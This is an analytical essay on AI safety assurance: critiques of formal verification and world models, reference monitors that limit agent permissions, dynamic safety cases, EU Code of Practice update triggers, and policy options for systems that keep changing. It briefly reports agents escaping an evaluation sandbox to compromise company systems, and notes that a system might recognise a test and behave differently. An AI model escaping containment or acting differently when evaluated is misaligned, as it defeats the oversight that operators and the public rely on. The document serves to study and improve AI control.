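Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had formally checked the onboard software but had no proof about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

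The most serious threats from AI also involve people, so they are harder to model than a landing. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not misinform anyone, a developer would have to know who will eventually read it and in what context. Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks that time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong.

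Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can examine them. The model also doesn't have to be exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

This works well for a pedestrian, whose top speed limits the possible movements. But after a long conversation with a persuasive AI system, a person might do almost anything people do, and hardly any useful specification holds for all of that. Narrowing the set of possible actions requires evidence about how people respond, which brings back the risk that they will learn to respond differently. Some defenders of the proposal accept this limit. They consider the proposal unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals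 do, and have in mind uses such as managing an electricity grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system might predict people well with a model that nobody can audit, and several capable systems that respond to one another could be much harder to predict than any one of them.

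A real guarantee can still need runtime monitoring, because it holds only as long as its assumptions do. The objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring unnecessary is still a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which leaves out the condition that the world model must hold.

### Practical work has moved to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop the idea. The original plan was to train specialised AI systems to do the modelling and proving, and to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in physical applications such as energy grids.

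Both plans have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says general AI models had improved so fast that the specialised training no longer seemed worth funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme.

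In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme moved £18 million from training AI to building tools for modelling and proof. The original plan was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely and aims to make society more resilient instead. The programme, which ends in late 2027, still aims to reach physical systems, but it has not shown that a guarantee can last when people adapt.

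Private investors are also funding efforts to prove software safe. *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports that the London startup is building an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* describes a larger company in the same field, whose founders include Clark Barrett, one of Dalrymple's co-authors.

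Software is a sensible place to start because a program's rules are already written down and a proof can cover every possible input, including those attackers have not yet thought of. In an earlier US military research programme, verified components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by test teams.

AI is also making proofs easier to produce, so operators could verify again after every update. But Ammann points out that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

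Guarantees for agents that keep learning in a changing environment are at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that discovers a promising shortcut. The robot's world model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. A verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had enough data. It could also reject risky updates to the robot's behaviour when traffic changed, for example by accepting an update only if it is an improvement under every world model that fits the data. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments yet. If forklift drivers change their habits, a world model can still fit the old data but no longer describe how they drive.

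### Replacing physical limits with permissions

The worst-case guarantees for cars and robots depend on physical limits, such as walking speed and tyre grip. There are no comparable limits on what a person may write to an AI agent, or what another company's agent may propose to it. Physical systems also change slowly, since owners replace their cars gradually. But someone who finds a message that misleads one copy of a model can share it within minutes, and it may work on every other copy.

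Developers can, however, create their own limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted. A separate component, the *reference monitor*, checks each action the model requests and blocks any that the security policy forbids. Shields for robots and ContrAgent's checks on tool calls use the same idea.

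Suppose a company has ten agents that pay suppliers, and a reference monitor limits each of them to $5,000 a day. Together, the agents can pay out at most $50,000 a day, no matter what the suppliers learn or what anyone writes to the agents. This limit still holds if the company changes the model, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. It doesn't guarantee that the payments are sensible, since all $50,000 could go to the wrong supplier.

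According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, such a guarantee depends on the policy, on the trusted components working correctly, and on every relevant action passing through the monitor. Each of these can change. If the company gives its agents a purchasing card that the monitor doesn't cover, the $50,000 limit no longer holds, even though the monitor still works. A more capable model may also find a flaw that earlier models missed, so the monitor has to withstand hostile use, as an operating system has to withstand hostile programs. This has already mattered in one incident, when agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

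The policy also stays valid for less time than it would in ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can request a fixed set of permissions. But an agent's task can change mid-conversation, and permissions that suited the old task may be too broad for the new one. Turning the user's words into a precise policy, and updating it safely as the task changes, is an open research problem.

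Controlling information is harder than controlling payments. The paper examines eleven real attacks on AI agents, all of which broke the rule that sensitive information must not reach untrusted places. Ordinary programs can label data and track where it goes, but a language model mixes all its inputs, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced a given sentence.

| Claim about an AI agent | What keeps it true | What could end it |
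|---|---|---|
| It pays out at most $5,000 a day | A monitor that checks every payment | A new way to pay, or a fault in the monitor |
| It never sends customer records outside the company | Control over every channel, and tracking of information through the model | A new channel, or a failure of the tracking |
| It does not try to mislead its users | Properties of the model that nobody can yet specify and verify | Retraining, or a situation unlike the tests |
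| It does not make public debate worse | The responses of millions of people | People changing how they use it or react to it |

The first claim is much easier to keep true than the last two. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes deception inside models from its scope, but a monitor still blocks a forbidden action even if the model intends harm. Testing intentions also raises a problem that testing brakes does not, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. The test results would then not match the system's behaviour in use, even on the first day.

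Restricting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, and it can still cause harm through the actions it is allowed to take. For example, an agent that advises people has to be able to send them messages, and no limit on its tool calls can ensure that the advice is good.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, reach a similar conclusion about cars, drones and robots that use large AI models. They would use the Simplex architecture, with the AI model as part of the unverified controller. They argue that full verification of a general-purpose model is still a long way off and should not be required for using one in a system whose safety depends on other parts.

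### Safety cases that change with the system

Developers can write a safety case for claims that nobody can prove. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, observe that companies in other industries usually write one before deployment and seldom revise it, because revision is slow and costly. They propose software that links each claim to its evidence and to safety performance indicators like those UL 4600 recommends for autonomous vehicles. When the system or an indicator changes, the software identifies the claims that may no longer hold, and people decide what to do. They demonstrate this on a template for arguing that a model's hacking abilities pose an acceptable risk.

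For example, a developer might claim that a model gives attackers little help because it solves only 8 of 200 difficult hacking tasks, below a threshold of 20. If the developer connects the model to new tools and it then solves 31, the software flags this claim and every conclusion that depends on it. A second indicator could track how long expert testers need to defeat the model's safeguards. If that time fell from 40 hours to 6 while the model stayed the same, the drop would show that people had learned how to defeat the safeguards faster.

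The method can only be as good as the argument it maintains. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the first version of that argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks. The software also cannot flag an assumption that nobody wrote down.

Zheng and colleagues call certification based only on a snapshot before deployment "poorly matched" to systems that keep changing. They want *continuous assurance cases*, in which evidence from use can strengthen, weaken or overturn a claim. An update that keeps a component's contract would need only local checks, but one that changes what the component's outputs mean could overturn several later claims. They also warn against combining proofs, test results and field data into one confidence score, because each depends on different assumptions. The rules for deciding which claims survive which changes have yet to be worked out.

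### Triggers and reporting intervals

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already contains some of these ideas. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. A company that signs it writes a report for each such model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report also describes the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and so in effect lists the assumptions behind it.

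The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and developments that cast doubt on the original tests. These triggers are broader than the Act's rule on substantial modifications because they can cover cases where people adapt to an unchanged model. If the company makes a deliberate change, it must update the report before release.

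The Code also requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed. In that case, a change in other people's behaviour leads to a new report only if the company notices it and considers it serious enough.

Developers' frameworks differ in what triggers a new assessment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework ties new assessments mainly to new models and to significant changes in how the company deploys existing ones. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months' worth of improvements from further training. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three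 to six months.

Assessments triggered by a set amount of change become more frequent when progress speeds up, while assessments scheduled every six months do not. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. If it grows a hundredfold, the same increase takes half as long, so assessments triggered by it come twice as often.

### A risk report three months later

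In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. In a separate November review, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

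If the pace of progress doubled, a reporting schedule based on the old pace would let twice as much change build up between reports.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis, so the threshold can be met before the change has fully happened.

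This is one case, and outsiders can check only part of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR's reviews and Anthropic's reports are judgements based on evidence and don't prove that a system meets a formal specification. The finding about the August report shows how an external review can correct such a judgement within months, provided the reviewer can see the internal data.

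### Four policy options

Regulators and companies could require fixed expiry dates, continuous monitoring, limits on updates, or notice to others when an agent changes.

An expiry date works even if nobody notices a problem, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, the system stops unless it passes again, which is much stronger than a deadline for a report. But AI Act certificates, which can last four or five years, would remain valid through many versions of a model. How short the period can be depends on how long a review takes. If a developer releases a new model every eight weeks and each review takes six, a review that starts at release finishes two weeks before the next model arrives. Stopping the system can also cause harm if hospitals or companies rely on it.

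Continuous monitoring can detect a change within hours or days, whatever caused it. It suits claims about permissions, since a reference monitor already checks every action. It is weaker for social effects, which may take years to appear and have many causes besides the AI system. Monitoring people's conversations with an AI system also intrudes on their privacy. In addition, an operator has little incentive to choose thresholds that would interrupt its business. Independent access to the data would reduce the incentive problem but could worsen the privacy problem.

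Restricting updates keeps a system close to the version that was tested. Restrictions are most useful where a small change could have large effects, and plans approved in advance, as for medical devices, can still allow routine improvements. But attackers and ordinary users keep learning while the system stays the same, and known faults take longer to fix. Developers can partly avoid these problems by restricting how the reference monitor and its policy can change, while updating the model more freely. This protects the limits on payments and tool calls, but not the quality of the agent's advice.

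One company's update can undermine another's guarantee, a problem that notice addresses and the other options mostly miss. A company whose agents deal with those of 30 others, each updated every eight weeks, would receive nearly four notices a week, and few people would read them all carefully. If developers had to say in each notice whether the update weakened any published promise, and one update in 20 did, only about one notice every five weeks would need a full check. Developers may object that notices reveal too much to competitors, as Anthropic did about the evidence it redacted, but they can say which promise has changed without explaining how the new model works.

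Notice of changes cannot cover behaviour that others rely on but nobody has promised, and it depends on senders being honest and prompt. Agents could therefore exchange version numbers and current promises at the start of each session. If an agent met a version that its operator had not checked, it could continue with narrower permissions, such as a lower payment limit, until someone had reviewed the changes.
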